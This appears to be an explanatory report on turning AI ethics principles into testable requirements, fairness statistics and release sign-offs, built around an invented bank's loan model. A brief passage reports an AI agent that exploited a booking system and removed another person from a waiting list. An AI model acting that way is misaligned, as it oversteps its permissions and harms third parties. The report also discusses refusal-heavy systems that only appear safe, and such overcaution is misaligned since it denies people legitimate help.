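  unless documentsMissing then RequestDocuments within 2 days
```

This rule contains a mistake. If documents are missing, the bank must ask for them instead of deciding, and nothing obliges it to decide once they arrive. The bank needs another rule that requires a decision at that point.

Calinescu and colleagues use the example of a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. They start with a principle, such as autonomy, and look for a concrete proxy for it, here whether the user agrees to the robot calling for help. They then match the proxy to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken answer, and write the rule. If the robot finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not agree, in which case it must not call during those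 four minutes.

Another rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the user falls and refuses help, and the alarm goes off a minute later, the robot can't obey both this rule and the ban on calling. Software that compares the rules finds this conflict, and the proposed repair shortens the ban to one minute.

A further check shows that requiring the user's consent would stop the robot from calling for help when the user is unconscious, which is when help is most needed. Limiting the requirement to responsive users fixes this, but the robot must then be able to tell whether a user is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

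These are impressive catches, and a team reading the rules could easily miss them. But the software works only with the rules and concerns people give it. It can show that a one-minute ban is compatible with the smoke alarm rule, but not whether one minute is enough respect for a person who has said no.

After repairing the rules, engineers can check a model of the robot's design against them. In one example, the designers had let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checking software produced a sequence of events in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the user fell, and so called for help too late. The check can find a fault like this before anyone builds the robot. It won't find a camera that fails to notice the fall, because the rule applies only after the robot has detected someone on the floor.

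The process can also end in cancelling the project, which Calinescu and colleagues count as a good result if the people involved cannot agree on the requirements or the robot would need abilities that are too expensive. User stories have no equivalent, since a team writes a backlog on the assumption that it will build something.

In a trial described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), eight people found writing SLEEC rules difficult and slow. Two were engineers, and six came from other fields, including law, medicine and philosophy. They checked their rules with the first version of the LEGOS-SLEEC tool, which did not point out simple mistakes, such as an undefined event, so they often had to guess what had gone wrong.

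*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) reports another experiment, which compared ways of collecting requirements. A structured procedure without automated checks produced 57 requirements, too many for people to validate by hand, and many were redundant or conflicting. With automated checks, participants resolved every problem the software found, usually within three rounds, but this took at least twice as long. A care robot may justify the extra time, but a small team with a release due within days will probably not spend it.

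The format also suits some values better than others. Redress fits easily because it is a response to an event, with a deadline. The equal opportunity gap fits less well because it is a property of thousands of decisions taken together, so no single application triggers it.

### What counts as evidence

The last row of the bank's table needs evidence and someone responsible for it. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, argue that lists such as ALTAI are mostly simple yes-or-no questions and give developers too little further guidance. They borrow the assurance case from fields such as aviation, where a company must present a safety claim, the argument for it and the supporting evidence. In their version, users state their ethical concerns, developers gather evidence on these, and ethics experts or regulators validate the evidence.

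To find out what the evidence should cover, they use a hazard analysis that starts from losses. For the bank, a loss might be that a creditworthy person goes without a loan. One hazard could be that the model was trained on very few borrowers who recently moved to the country, and the unsafe action would be to recommend refusal on that basis. The resulting requirement, to send such applications to a loan officer, doesn't appear in any of the three translations of "be fair" above. Starting from a possible loss can reveal requirements that nobody would find by defining "fair" more carefully.

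Zhou and Chen tried the approach on a system that shortlists job applicants. It requires much more work from a team than ticking a checklist item, because someone outside the team has to find the evidence convincing.

Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises*, propose a lighter process for small companies that make medical AI and have no ethics staff. When a task affects patients, clinicians or others outside the company, the team sets testable acceptance criteria and measures of fairness and transparency early, and revisits them whenever it changes the model. Nemteanu and colleagues distinguish ordinary software, which should give the same result every time, from a model's predictions, which may vary between runs. A single test can show whether a database field exists, but for predictions the team has to set an acceptable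 range and check it over several runs and for different groups of patients. The bank also needs several runs, because a gap of 4.8 points in a single run is weak evidence that the true gap is below five.

Work that affects only people inside the company, including exploratory research, is exempt from the extra scrutiny. This keeps the burden small, but important choices may go unexamined. For example, a bank's data scientists could decide who counts as "qualified" during an exploratory study, long before the formal process begins.

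The framework's designers planned to pilot it on a patient-monitoring product and a data pipeline. They intended to record the hours spent on each phase, the number and kind of fairness measures, and staff opinions. Those records would show whether the process is practical for a small company, but not whether patients get fairer treatment.

Documents can serve as evidence too. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) derived 43 ethical requirements for the documentation that developers publish with AI models, such as "Explain measures for protecting privacy of data subjects". A reader can easily check whether a document includes this explanation, but the document can meet the requirement even if the measures it describes are poor. All ten published documents in the study explained the quality of the data, training or results, but developers tended to overlook fairness,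 user autonomy and explainability.

### Where people and methods run short

People have the most trouble moving from a concern to an action. In eleven training sessions run by Prégent and Grinbaum, participants readily raised ethical questions but struggled to turn them into practical measures. The trainers therefore made them name the requirement at stake before choosing measures from a prepared list. They also limited the number of measures, typically to eight, because people otherwise tended to pick dozens.

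Lawyers quickly raised privacy and discrimination, many engineers began with technical robustness, and some technical experts focused on one problem and missed the others. Some groups never agreed. If these differences are typical, the bank's requirements will depend partly on who helps write them, which is a good reason to choose the participants before drafting. The trainers collected feedback informally and did not measure what anyone learned.

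Published methods give a team much more help with discovering that its users care about fairness than with proving that the finished product is fair. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, surveyed 51 methods for building human values into software. Most were for the early phases, requirements and design, and far fewer helped with implementation and testing. Thirty-one were ways to capture values from stakeholders or other sources, and only 14 came with software that automated any of the work.

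Kuehnert and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern among tools for responsible AI. Most of the tools dealt with data, modelling and testing, and few addressed the early decisions about whether to build a system and how to frame the problem. Much of the contrast is probably due to differences in what the two reviews examined. Shahin and colleagues covered software of every kind and methods published up to 2020, whereas the later review covered only AI, where researchers have produced many techniques for measuring models. The later review also defined testing as checking that a system works correctly, and put checks against fairness thresholds under a separate heading, validation.

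Few of the tools come with evidence that they work. The later review found mention of a usability or effectiveness check for only 36.3% of its tools, and that figure includes hypothetical case studies.

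## Which ethical requirements can an automated test check?

A script can check the bank's limit of five percentage points by simple subtraction. Like any automated test, it establishes only that one version of a system gave certain outputs for certain inputs. The result's implications for fairness depend on how many applicants the bank tested, which difference it measured and what it would have counted as a wrong answer.

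### Comparing groups

Suppose the bank runs its model on 650 past loans, 500 to people in group A and 150 to people in group B, and counts everyone who repaid as qualified. In group A, the model recommends approval for 320 of the 400 people who repaid and 30 of the 100 who did not. In group B, it recommends approval for 72 of the 100 people who repaid and 9 of the 50 who did not.

Engineers can calculate several measures from these counts. In the table, P(approved | B) means the share of people in group B whom the model approves.

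| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | P(approved \| B) ÷ P(approved \| A) | 54% ÷ 70% = 0.77 |
| Demographic parity difference | P(approved \| A) − P(approved \| B) | 70% − 54% = 16 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | P(approved \| qualified, A) − P(approved \| qualified, B) | 80% − 72% = 8 points |

The ratio and the parity difference use the same two approval rates but can give opposite impressions. If a lender approves 5% of one group and 3% of another, the difference is only two percentage points, but the ratio is 0.6. If it approves 95% and 77%, the difference is 18 points, but the ratio is 0.81, which is closer to parity.

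A common cut-off for the ratio is the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the rule as a trigger for further investigation. If a company hires 50 of 100 applicants from the majority and 30 of 100 from a minority, the ratio is 0.6, well below the cut-off of 0.8. The bank's 0.77 is also below it. That is a reason to look for a cause, which the ratio itself cannot supply. (Some laws require audits based on such ratios, a matter for the next section.)

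Someone has to choose the groups before any of these measures can be calculated, and teams have found this hard. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022), 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies had trouble choosing a performance measure, deciding which groups mattered most and finding data on them. Seven teams attended two workshops, two to six weeks apart, on planning how to compare performance across groups. The researchers encouraged them to carry on in between, but none of the teams had discussed the first workshop's topics by the second. Software for calculating the measures was already available then, so a lack of formulas was probably not what held these teams up.

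### How much of the gap is chance?

The bank's equal opportunity gap is eight points, which is over the limit, so the script fails the build (it marks the new version as unfit for release). But only 100 qualified people in group B took part in the test, and a different 100 might have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample:

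```
SE = √( pA × (1 − pA) / nA  +  pB × (1 − pB) / nB )
   = √( 0.80 × 0.20 / 400   +  0.72 × 0.28 / 100 )
   ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

95% interval = 8 ± 1.96 × 4.9 ≈ −2 to +18 points
```

Here pA and pB are the approval rates among qualified people, and nA and nB are the numbers of qualified people. Roughly, the interval contains the values of the true gap that fit the data reasonably well. It includes zero, so the test has failed the build on data compatible with no gap. The data are also compatible with a gap of 17 points, so the bank can't dismiss the result as a false alarm.

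False alarms would be common with samples of this size. If the model really approved 80% of qualified people in both groups, the measured gap would exceed five points in either direction about a quarter of the time.

The reverse error is harder to notice because nobody investigates a test that passes. Suppose the next version of the model approves 77 of the 100 qualified people in group B and still 80% in group A. The gap is now three points, so the build passes. But the interval runs from about −6 to +12 points, so the true gap could be more than twice the limit. If the true gap were ten points, a test of this size would still pass the model about one time in six.

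More data from group B would reduce both errors, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from that group. Even an unlimited number of people from group A would reduce the margin of error only from 9.6 points to 8.8. If approval rates are near 80%, the bank needs about 490 qualified people in each group for a margin of five points, and about 3,070 in each for a margin of two.

The bank should decide how large a gap to tolerate separately from how much evidence to require, and without looking at the sample size. If it raises the limit to 15 points because the test keeps failing, it allows more discrimination because it has too little data. A better rule has three outcomes. The build passes if the whole interval lies within five points of zero and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. Any other result is inconclusive and goes to a person who can ask for more data, examine individual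 applications or hold the release.

Under this rule, a model passes only if there is enough evidence that it meets the requirement, which can take a lot of data. If there is no true gap, the bank needs about 1,350 qualified people in each group for an 80% chance of a pass. If the true gap is three points, which the bank has said it can accept, it needs about 6,600 in each group for the same chance. A small lender may never have that many, so its result will usually be inconclusive, but this is still more useful than a pass that depends largely on luck.

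Teams should also decide in advance how many comparisons they will make. If a script makes ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

### Why a model can't pass every fairness test

Even with unlimited data, the bank would have to choose between measures. It might want calibration, which means that if the model gives people an 80% chance of repaying, about 80% of them repay, whichever group they belong to. It might also want equal error rates, which means that the model wrongly refuses the same share of good borrowers in each group and wrongly approves the same share of bad ones.

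In a simple example, a bank's model gives 100 applicants in each group either a high or a low score. A high score means an 80% chance of repaying, and a low score means a 20% chance. The bank approves everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 50 people, of whom 40 would repay | 20 people, of whom 16 would repay |
| Low score | 50 people, of whom 10 would repay | 80 people, of whom 16 would repay |
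| Would repay in total | 50 | 32 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Approved, among those who would not | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated, but a good borrower is much more likely to be refused in group B than in group A. This is because the base rate, the share of borrowers who would repay, is 50% in group A and 32% in group B. With calibrated scores, borrowers with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group. Group B's lower base rate therefore means that a larger share of its members have low scores, including a larger share of its good borrowers.

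The bank could try to close the gap by approving some people in group B with low scores. It would need to approve ten more good borrowers to bring their approval rate up to about 80%. The model's scores don't separate these borrowers from the others with low scores, so the bank would have to lend to about 50 people to reach ten who would repay. The other 40 would have loans they could not repay. The error rates would still be unequal, because the bank would then be approving 44 of the 68 bad borrowers in group B, or 65%, compared with 20% in group A.

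Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the general result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Calibration and equal error rates can both hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the model predicts perfectly. More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict but will not eliminate it for a real lender.

Choosing the test is therefore an ethical decision, because it determines who bears the model's mistakes. IMDA suggests asking whether false approvals or false refusals are worse, and whether a person reviews the output. In its hiring example, an employer mainly wants to avoid missing good candidates. If a recruiter checks the recommendations, IMDA suggests comparing the share of suitable candidates the system finds in each group. The difference between these shares is the equal opportunity gap. If nobody checks them, IMDA suggests comparing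 how often each group's recommended candidates turn out to be suitable.

This is sensible advice for an employer, since a recruiter can screen out unsuitable candidates but will never meet the suitable ones the system rejected. But both questions are about what the employer wants, and the rejected candidates might answer them differently. The bank's base rates also need scrutiny before anyone treats them as facts about people. If the bank used to charge group B higher interest, that may have caused some of those borrowers to default.

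### Changing one detail

The swap test from the previous section checks that changing the applicant's sex leaves the recommendation unchanged. It does not require a record of who repaid, and it also works for other details that should not matter, such as a name.

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presented Themis, an early tool for testing whether software discriminates. Themis takes a description of the valid inputs, such as the possible ages, incomes and sexes of applicants, and automatically generates test cases to measure how often changing a protected attribute changes the decision. The researchers tried it on 20 systems, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination, and found that techniques for removing discrimination failed in many situations.

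Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues extended the idea to language in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which introduced CheckList, a method for writing automated tests that, despite its name, has little in common with an ethics checklist. It uses three kinds of test. The first uses simple sentences with a known right answer. The second changes a detail, such as a name or place, and checks that the output stays the same. The third makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the model rate it as more positive.

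Ribeiro and colleagues used templates to test whether systems that classify the mood of a text would rate a bare statement of someone's identity as positive or negative. The commercial systems rated such statements as neutral. A version of the language model BERT always rated them as negative for people described as black, atheist, gay or lesbian, but as positive for people described as Asian or straight. The researchers cautioned that passing such simple tests showed only that the commercial systems were not unfair enough to fail them.

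In a user study of CheckList, a structured method for testing language models, 18 people with experience in language technology spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those using CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many faults. This is good evidence that a structured method helps people find faults in a short session, but it is not evidence that ethics checklists work, because the participants were testing for faults of every kind. The study also did not follow what developers did about the faults afterwards.

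Both tools predate today's chatbots, but the technique is still in use. IMDA calls it perturbation testing and recommends going beyond obvious swaps. A tester can add indirect cues, such as a career break to care for a child, and combine them, since a system may treat mothers differently without treating all women differently. IMDA also recommends reading the system's explanations. A script that compares only decisions would pass a hiring system that recommends the same candidate after the swap but now describes him as naturally suited to the job because he is a man.

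One of IMDA's case studies covers Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose software scores candidates' interview answers. Asenion, a testing company, created imaginary candidates of different races and genders and gave them identical answers, so that the quality of the answers could not explain any difference in scores. It then applied the four-fifths rule to the results. The test leaves out differences in how people speak and write, so a system could pass it and still mark down phrasing that one group tends to use.

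With a generative model, the tester also has to allow for outputs that vary from run to run. Suppose swapping the applicant's sex changes 30 decisions in 1,000. If rerunning the original applications changes 28, the swap probably had very little effect. If rerunning them changes none, the 30 changes are strong evidence that the model is using the applicant's sex.

Even a perfect result would not make the group comparison unnecessary, because occupation or part-time work can still stand in for an applicant's sex.

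### Personal data and accessibility

Privacy and accessibility are easier to test automatically in one respect, because many of the faults have a recognisable form. A program can search a chatbot's replies for strings shaped like email addresses, card numbers or national identity numbers. A stronger test is to plant an invented customer in the database, so that the tester knows exactly which details must not appear, then ask the chatbot about her in many ways and fail the build if it ever reveals her address.

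A scan for patterns misses a lot of identifying information. It won't flag "the headteacher in the village who missed two payments", although her neighbours would know who she was. It may also flag an order number that looks like a telephone number. IMDA says that rule-based checks suit objective and verifiable criteria, but warns that they can miss alternative spellings or paraphrases.

One alternative is to have a second AI model read the output. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a guide to the free testing tool Project Moonshot, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge a test for data disclosure. The tool turns the score into a grade from A to E. A grade is convenient for comparing versions but is a poor pass mark for privacy, because the average will still look excellent if one reply in 500 reveals a customer's medical history. The bank should therefore read every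 leak the tool reports.

For accessibility, a program can calculate the contrast between text and background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, use this formula:

```
contrast = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)
```

L1 is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The level that organisations most often adopt requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Mid-grey text (colour code #999999) on white has a ratio of about 2.8 and fails. The contrast check is close to an ideal automated test because the standard sets the limit, the calculation gives the same result every time, and the developer can see from a failure what to change.

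Other accessibility checks establish less. A program can confirm that every image has a text description for blind users, but a description that reads "image1" would pass. It can also press the Tab key repeatedly to check whether someone can reach the "Appeal" button without a mouse. But the bank has to watch disabled people use the service to learn whether a person with dyslexia will understand the refusal letter well enough to want to appeal.

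### When nobody has written down the right answer

A test oracle is the source testers use to determine the correct output. The oracle for the contrast test is a number in a standard, and the oracle for the name-swap test is the system's own output before the name was swapped. There may be no oracle for a chatbot's reply to a distressed customer.

Tan, Wang and Li (2026), in *Ethics Testing*, address this problem for systems that generate text, code, images and video. They argue that researchers have concentrated on discrimination and neglected other harms. Unlike a name-swap test, their method expects the system's behaviour to change. The tester changes a harmless request to include something harmful, and the system should respond with a warning or a refusal. The test fails if the system simply carries out the request.

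The harms come from a published classification with 13 subcategories, such as threats of violence, scams and the promotion of self-harm. The tester can therefore measure coverage as the share of subcategories that the tests have reached. Full coverage would not mean the system is safe, since each subcategory contains endless possible requests, but gaps in coverage show the team what it has not yet tried.

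Tan and colleagues illustrate the method with five small case studies. They generally found that systems gave a warning for one version of a harmful request but not for another with much the same meaning. One case study compares the images and videos that a single service produces from similar requests. The tester does not need to know the right response, because inconsistent treatment is itself a sign that something is wrong, although two consistent responses could both be wrong. The case studies rest on a handful of requests, and two of them used older software (ChatGPT 3.5 and an image generator built on DALL·E 3), so they do not show how often current systems fail.

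A test that requires a warning whenever a harmful phrase appears can reject good answers. For example, a charity might ask for help designing a form on which children can report violence. Most people would want the system to help, but a helpful answer without a warning would fail the test. If the developers trained the system to pass, it might become useless to the charity. IMDA notes more generally that a system which refuses most requests can appear safe without being so, and recommends also testing whether a system still answers legitimate questions.

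A person or a program then has to classify each answer. Human experts are slow and sometimes disagree, so teams often use an AI model as the judge. IMDA warns that such a judge can have the same faults as the system under test, change its verdict between runs and favour longer answers. IMDA recommends that experts check a sample.

When harmful replies are rare, even a fairly accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 harmful replies and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false. A release gate that relied on these flags without review would mostly block releases over harmless replies.

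The number of test requests matters too. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with extra unusual cases where the risk is high. If a system passes 50 requests that fairly represent what users will ask, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. After 200 passes, it could still be as high as about 1.5%. That rate may be fine for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but not for one that answers questions about overdoses.

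AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add a further problem because they can reach a correct result through unacceptable behaviour. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that an agent assigned to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user had a place might have passed the agent.

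Singapore's kit for testing agents, launched in October 2026, checks the outcome and also which tools the agent used, what information it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions. Much of this is easier to automate than judging a conversation. For example, a gym could list the actions that a booking agent may take, and a script could search the agent's log for anything else. But if the list allows the agent to "edit the waiting list", the script would not flag an agent that removed a stranger from it.

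### AI Verify

Singapore also has a broader scheme, AI Verify, which shows how much of an ethical framework people have so far managed to turn into tests. The current version, the *AI Verify Testing Framework* (IMDA and AI Verify Foundation, 2025), has 11 principles, each divided into outcomes that a company should achieve, processes for achieving them and evidence that it has done so. For each process, the company answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

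Singapore launched the AI Verify scheme as a pilot in May 2022 and published the code in June 2023, according to the AI Verify Foundation's web page, *AI Verify Testing Framework*. An update on 29 May 2025 extended the scheme to generative AI, and this was still the latest version on the page in late November 2026.

Only five of the framework's roughly 110 processes are labeled "technical testing". One covers explainability, one safety, one robustness and two fairness. The company supplies results from testing tools for these five, and documents such as a policy, a log or a record of staff training for the rest, which include all the processes on accountability, human oversight and transparency.

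The label is a rough guide to what a program can check. Some documentary items involve tests, including a swap test for fairness, a search for personal data in generated text and a check that repeated runs on the same input give similar results. People also make important decisions within the technical items. The system's owner chooses the fairness measure, and for generative AI the company decides which of its staff will judge whether the scores are acceptable. IMDA's guide states that no single pass mark can apply to all applications.

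The technical test for explainability calculates how much each input contributed to a model's output. A data scientist at the bank might learn from it that "months in current job" had a large effect, which would help in finding faults. But the refused applicant needs to know whether the bank has the right number of months on record and what she can do if it doesn't, and the test leaves this out.

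Under one of the documentary items, the company should, where feasible, consult affected communities about the correct definition of fairness and keep evidence that it did. No testing tool could provide this consultation. The item comes closer than IMDA's two questions to giving the rejected candidates a say. But the evidence required is a record of the consultation, so holding a meeting is enough for a "Yes", as it is for some of deon's questions.

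### What a program can check

The table sorts common principles by how much of each an automated test can cover. "Testable" means a program can check the requirement once people have set the limit.

| Principle | What a program can check | What people have to judge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Whether outputs for the same input stay within a set range | How wide the range should be | Testable |
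| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when testers add typing errors or noise | Which disturbances matter in real use | Testable |
| Fairness | Gaps between groups, and changes in output after a swap | Which measure and groups to use, and how large a gap to tolerate | Partly testable |
| Privacy | Known patterns or planted records in the output, and deletion on request | Whether the organisation should hold the data at all | Partly testable |
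| Accessibility | Contrast, missing image descriptions and use without a mouse | Whether disabled people can do what they came to do | Partly testable |
| Avoiding harm | Responses to listed kinds of harmful request | Whether a response is harmful in context, and which harms the list lacks | Partly testable |
| Transparency | Whether a notice or explanation appears | Whether it is true and its readers understand it | Partly testable |
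| Human oversight | Whether the system refers uncertain cases to a person and keeps to its permissions | Whether that person has the time and authority to disagree | Partly testable |
| Accountability | Whether a record contains a name | Whether the named person really answers for the result | Only judged |
| Dignity | Little beyond banned words | Whether people feel that the system has treated them with respect | Only judged |
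| Benefit to society | Some of the costs, such as energy use | Whether the system is worth building | Only judged |

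## Who signs off, and what can a sign-off stop?

A script can't determine whether the bank's loan officers really reconsider a refusal when an applicant appeals, so a person has to judge that and sign their answer. Whether that sign-off can stop a release depends on what happens when the person says no.

### A record for one item

A tick in a file gives too little information to be useful six months later. The table shows a fuller record for the bank's appeal requirement, with invented names.

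| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Can refused applicants appeal to a loan officer who took no part in the refusal? |
| Answer | Yes |
| Evidence | Appeals log for November 2026, and ten appeal files chosen by the internal auditor |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of complaints |
| Approver | Tom Reid, chief risk officer |
| Date and version | 1 December 2026, version 4.2 of the model |
| Exception | Replies to postal appeals may take 15 working days until 1 March 2027 |
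| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the bank changes the model or the appeals team |

The owner does the work, and the approver can reject it. The bank separates the two roles because Marsh runs the appeals process and so has an obvious reason to conclude that it works well. A company of five people may have nobody to spare for the second role. If so, the record should at least show that one person did both.

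Without a field for exceptions, Marsh would have to choose between answering "yes" falsely and delaying the whole release because of slow post. The exception has an end date because a temporary allowance that nobody has to renew tends to become permanent. The sign-off also expires, because it describes one version of the model and one set of staff, and the bank will change both.

### What the gate can check

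A release gate can read this record automatically. In Python, the check might look like this:

```python
def may_release(record, version, today):
    needed = ["item", "answer", "evidence", "owner",
              "approver", "version", "signed_on", "expires"]
    return (all(record.get(field) for field in needed)
            and record["answer"] == "yes"
            and record["owner"] != record["approver"]
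            and record["version"] == version
            and record["signed_on"] <= today <= record["expires"])
```

The function blocks the release if a field is empty, the answer is anything but "yes", one person holds both roles, or the sign-off has expired or belongs to another version. These checks are worth having because they catch items that nobody got round to, which is the most common kind of neglect.

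But the function would accept the letter "x" as evidence. It also ignores the exception, so the release would go ahead even if Marsh answered "yes" and added that applicants from half the branches can't appeal yet.

The bank can make it harder to give a false answer by having the script calculate from the appeals log how long each reply took. But the script can check only what the complaints staff have entered. If they enter an appeal only when they start work on it, every reply will look punctual. Someone has to compare the log with the letters that arrived, which is why the evidence includes files that the auditor chose.

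Someone at the bank will also be able to override the gate, because being unable to release an urgent security fix is worse than releasing one without a sign-off. Each override should leave its own record of who made it and why. If overrides become common, the gate has stopped working, even if the sign-offs look complete.

### What practitioners wanted

Few AI teams seem to have worked this way in 2020. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020), practitioners described fairness work that depended on someone happening to notice a problem. One data scientist said an engineer would occasionally spot something that looked unfair, discuss it with colleagues and find a fix. Others said these conversations started because people sat near each other.

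The study involved 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, who worked on 37 products, services or consulting projects. Product and program managers were the largest group, followed closely by data scientists and machine learning engineers. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and the fourth was an intern there. They began with 14 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes. They showed the interviewees a surgical checklist but no AI checklist, presumably to avoid influencing their ideas about the content, though the paper doesn't give a reason.

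Meanwhile, two of the researchers and some colleagues at Microsoft drafted a fairness checklist from earlier lists and research. They tested it in two rounds of 90-minute workshops. The first round had eight workshops with 19 participants, and the second had 19 workshops with 21 participants. Participants used notes to suggest adding, changing or removing items, and coloured dots to mark items that would be especially easy or hard for their team. In the second round, they also saw storyboards (short comic strips) of a checklist going well or badly in a company, and drew their own. The researchers revised the list after each round.

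Participants wanted the checklist to fit moments when their team already stops, such as a design review. The study calls these "pause points", a term from medicine, and most participants could name one for every stage of a project. The timing matters because, as several participants explained, official steps get time and staff, while a busy team drops everything else first. One said that they were paid to go fast and that competitors were on a weekly cadence.

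They also wanted a way to stop a release without facing personal consequences. One participant said that without a set time for raising concerns, the only way to raise one was to be an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another had heard senior staff urge a room full of junior designers to act ethically and not worry about their careers, advice that is hard to follow. Several compared what they wanted to a "big red button" from software security, which anyone could press without becoming known as a troublemaker.

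A checklist could make concerns easier to raise in a meeting, because people can say "item 3.3 isn't done" instead of "I think this is wrong". But a missing sign-off can stop a product only if management has agreed in advance that it will. Participants made the same point and asked for support from leaders. One recalled that teams at their company didn't use to hold a release over accessibility faults but now definitely do. Another said that checks on whether software worked in other languages began with individual programmers and took years to reach the rest of the company.

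Some managers wanted fairness among the measures by which the company judged them. One imagined a vice president looking each quarter at a list of product managers marked green, yellow or red. Others feared exactly this kind of thing. One participant warned that an item asking whether the team had met some number would be easy to game "without making things more fair", and another said that product managers' rewards already encouraged them to look as if they had done the right thing. A third remembered security checklists that people had completed in the belief that they were then secure. (The wider case against box-ticking comes in the next section.)

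Both sides have a point, and the bank can't fully satisfy both. The head of data science can always find a reason to approve the model if there is no limit on the gap, such as five percentage points. But a limit will tempt somebody to look for a test sample on which the gap falls just under it, at 4.9 points. It would probably help to have the sample chosen by someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the release.

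These are opinions about how a checklist might work. Madaio and colleagues did not measure whether the list changed any product, and planned to pilot it with teams later. They recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues. Their doubts about checklists are therefore stronger evidence than their enthusiasm.

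### The six stages of the Microsoft checklist

The *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio et al. covers a system from the first idea to maintenance after launch.

| Stage | Suggested pause points | One of the tasks | If the team can't fix a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envision | Envisioning meetings, product approval meetings | Consider whether the system should exist | Document why, and consider aborting development |
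| Define | Specification and design reviews | Set fairness criteria and acceptable deviations from them | Document why, and consider aborting development |
| Prototype | Go/no-go discussions, code reviews | Test with users from different groups, even if the system meets the criteria | Document why, and consider aborting development |
| Build | Go/no-go discussions, reviews before shipping | Assess the criteria again on the production system | Document why, and consider aborting development |
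| Launch | Final review before launch | Set up a process for deciding when to shut the system down | Document why, and consider aborting deployment |
| Evolve | Regular product reviews | Watch for groups of users whom nobody expected | Document why, and consider rollback or shutdown |

The checklist has no numerical thresholds. The team defines its own fairness criteria and decides how far the system may depart from them, so there is no preset number to game, although a team could still game a number it sets itself. Most items begin with a verb such as "scrutinize" or "solicit" because the list is meant to start discussions. It also covers things that few automated tests would, such as who will gain or lose power because of the system.

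The checklist is a weak means of stopping a release. "Consider aborting development" appears repeatedly, but a team can complete the item just by considering it, as with some of deon's questions. The checklist has no space for an owner, an approver or a date. One item tells the team to escalate harms from sensitive or hostile uses to leadership, but it comes in the first stage, before anyone has built anything. The checklist doesn't specify who may end the project if the team disagrees.

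This was partly deliberate, since the preamble calls the items a starting point for each team to adapt. A company could easily add the missing fields. Participants had said that consulting people from different groups and monitoring fairness after launch were particularly hard to fit into their work. The researchers kept both tasks and put consultation into nearly every stage, hoping the list would lead companies to change. If those tasks are still hard to fit in, many teams that use the list honestly will have items they can't complete and will need somewhere to record that.

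### Whose job is it?

Some of the same researchers later studied what adapting the list involves. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations for about an hour each. The participants described a recent project, edited the checklist for it while thinking aloud, and drew how the work would go in their team. Only three had already used this checklist, so most of the results describe what they expected to happen. A fourth, who managed data scientists in health consulting, had used deon and described setting aside part of a half-day kickoff meeting for the team's ethics checklist.

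Choosing which items to keep was the smaller part of the work. Someone also had to turn each item into a task, assign it and decide how urgent it was. One participant loved the question about who gains and loses power but expected colleagues to respond, "Well, what do I do about that?" Many participants wanted the items in their teams' task-tracking software. That would make the work visible, though a fairness check would need a new task for every release.

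Most participants saw adapting the list as a job for the product or project manager, who already handled legal and compliance forms. But in nearly all the interviews, participants were unsure who should do the work or who could decide that an item was complete. A consultant to several companies said the template didn't improve because it had no clear owner.

Several participants wanted an "approver". One product manager wanted an adviser with training in responsible AI to read the completed list, point out what the team had missed and judge whether the project should go ahead. The manager did not know who had the authority to make that final decision, or whether it should be someone senior or someone with expertise in fairness. The manager's account is stronger evidence than most of the study offers, because the manager was one of the three participants who had used the checklist.

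The user of deon disagreed about approvers, saying that people would treat the checklist as "busywork" if a compliance officer imposed it on every project. This participant preferred to give data scientists framing and tools to press decision-makers. That may work in a team with a receptive manager, but it leaves data scientists dependent on persuasion, which the participants in 2020 wanted to escape.

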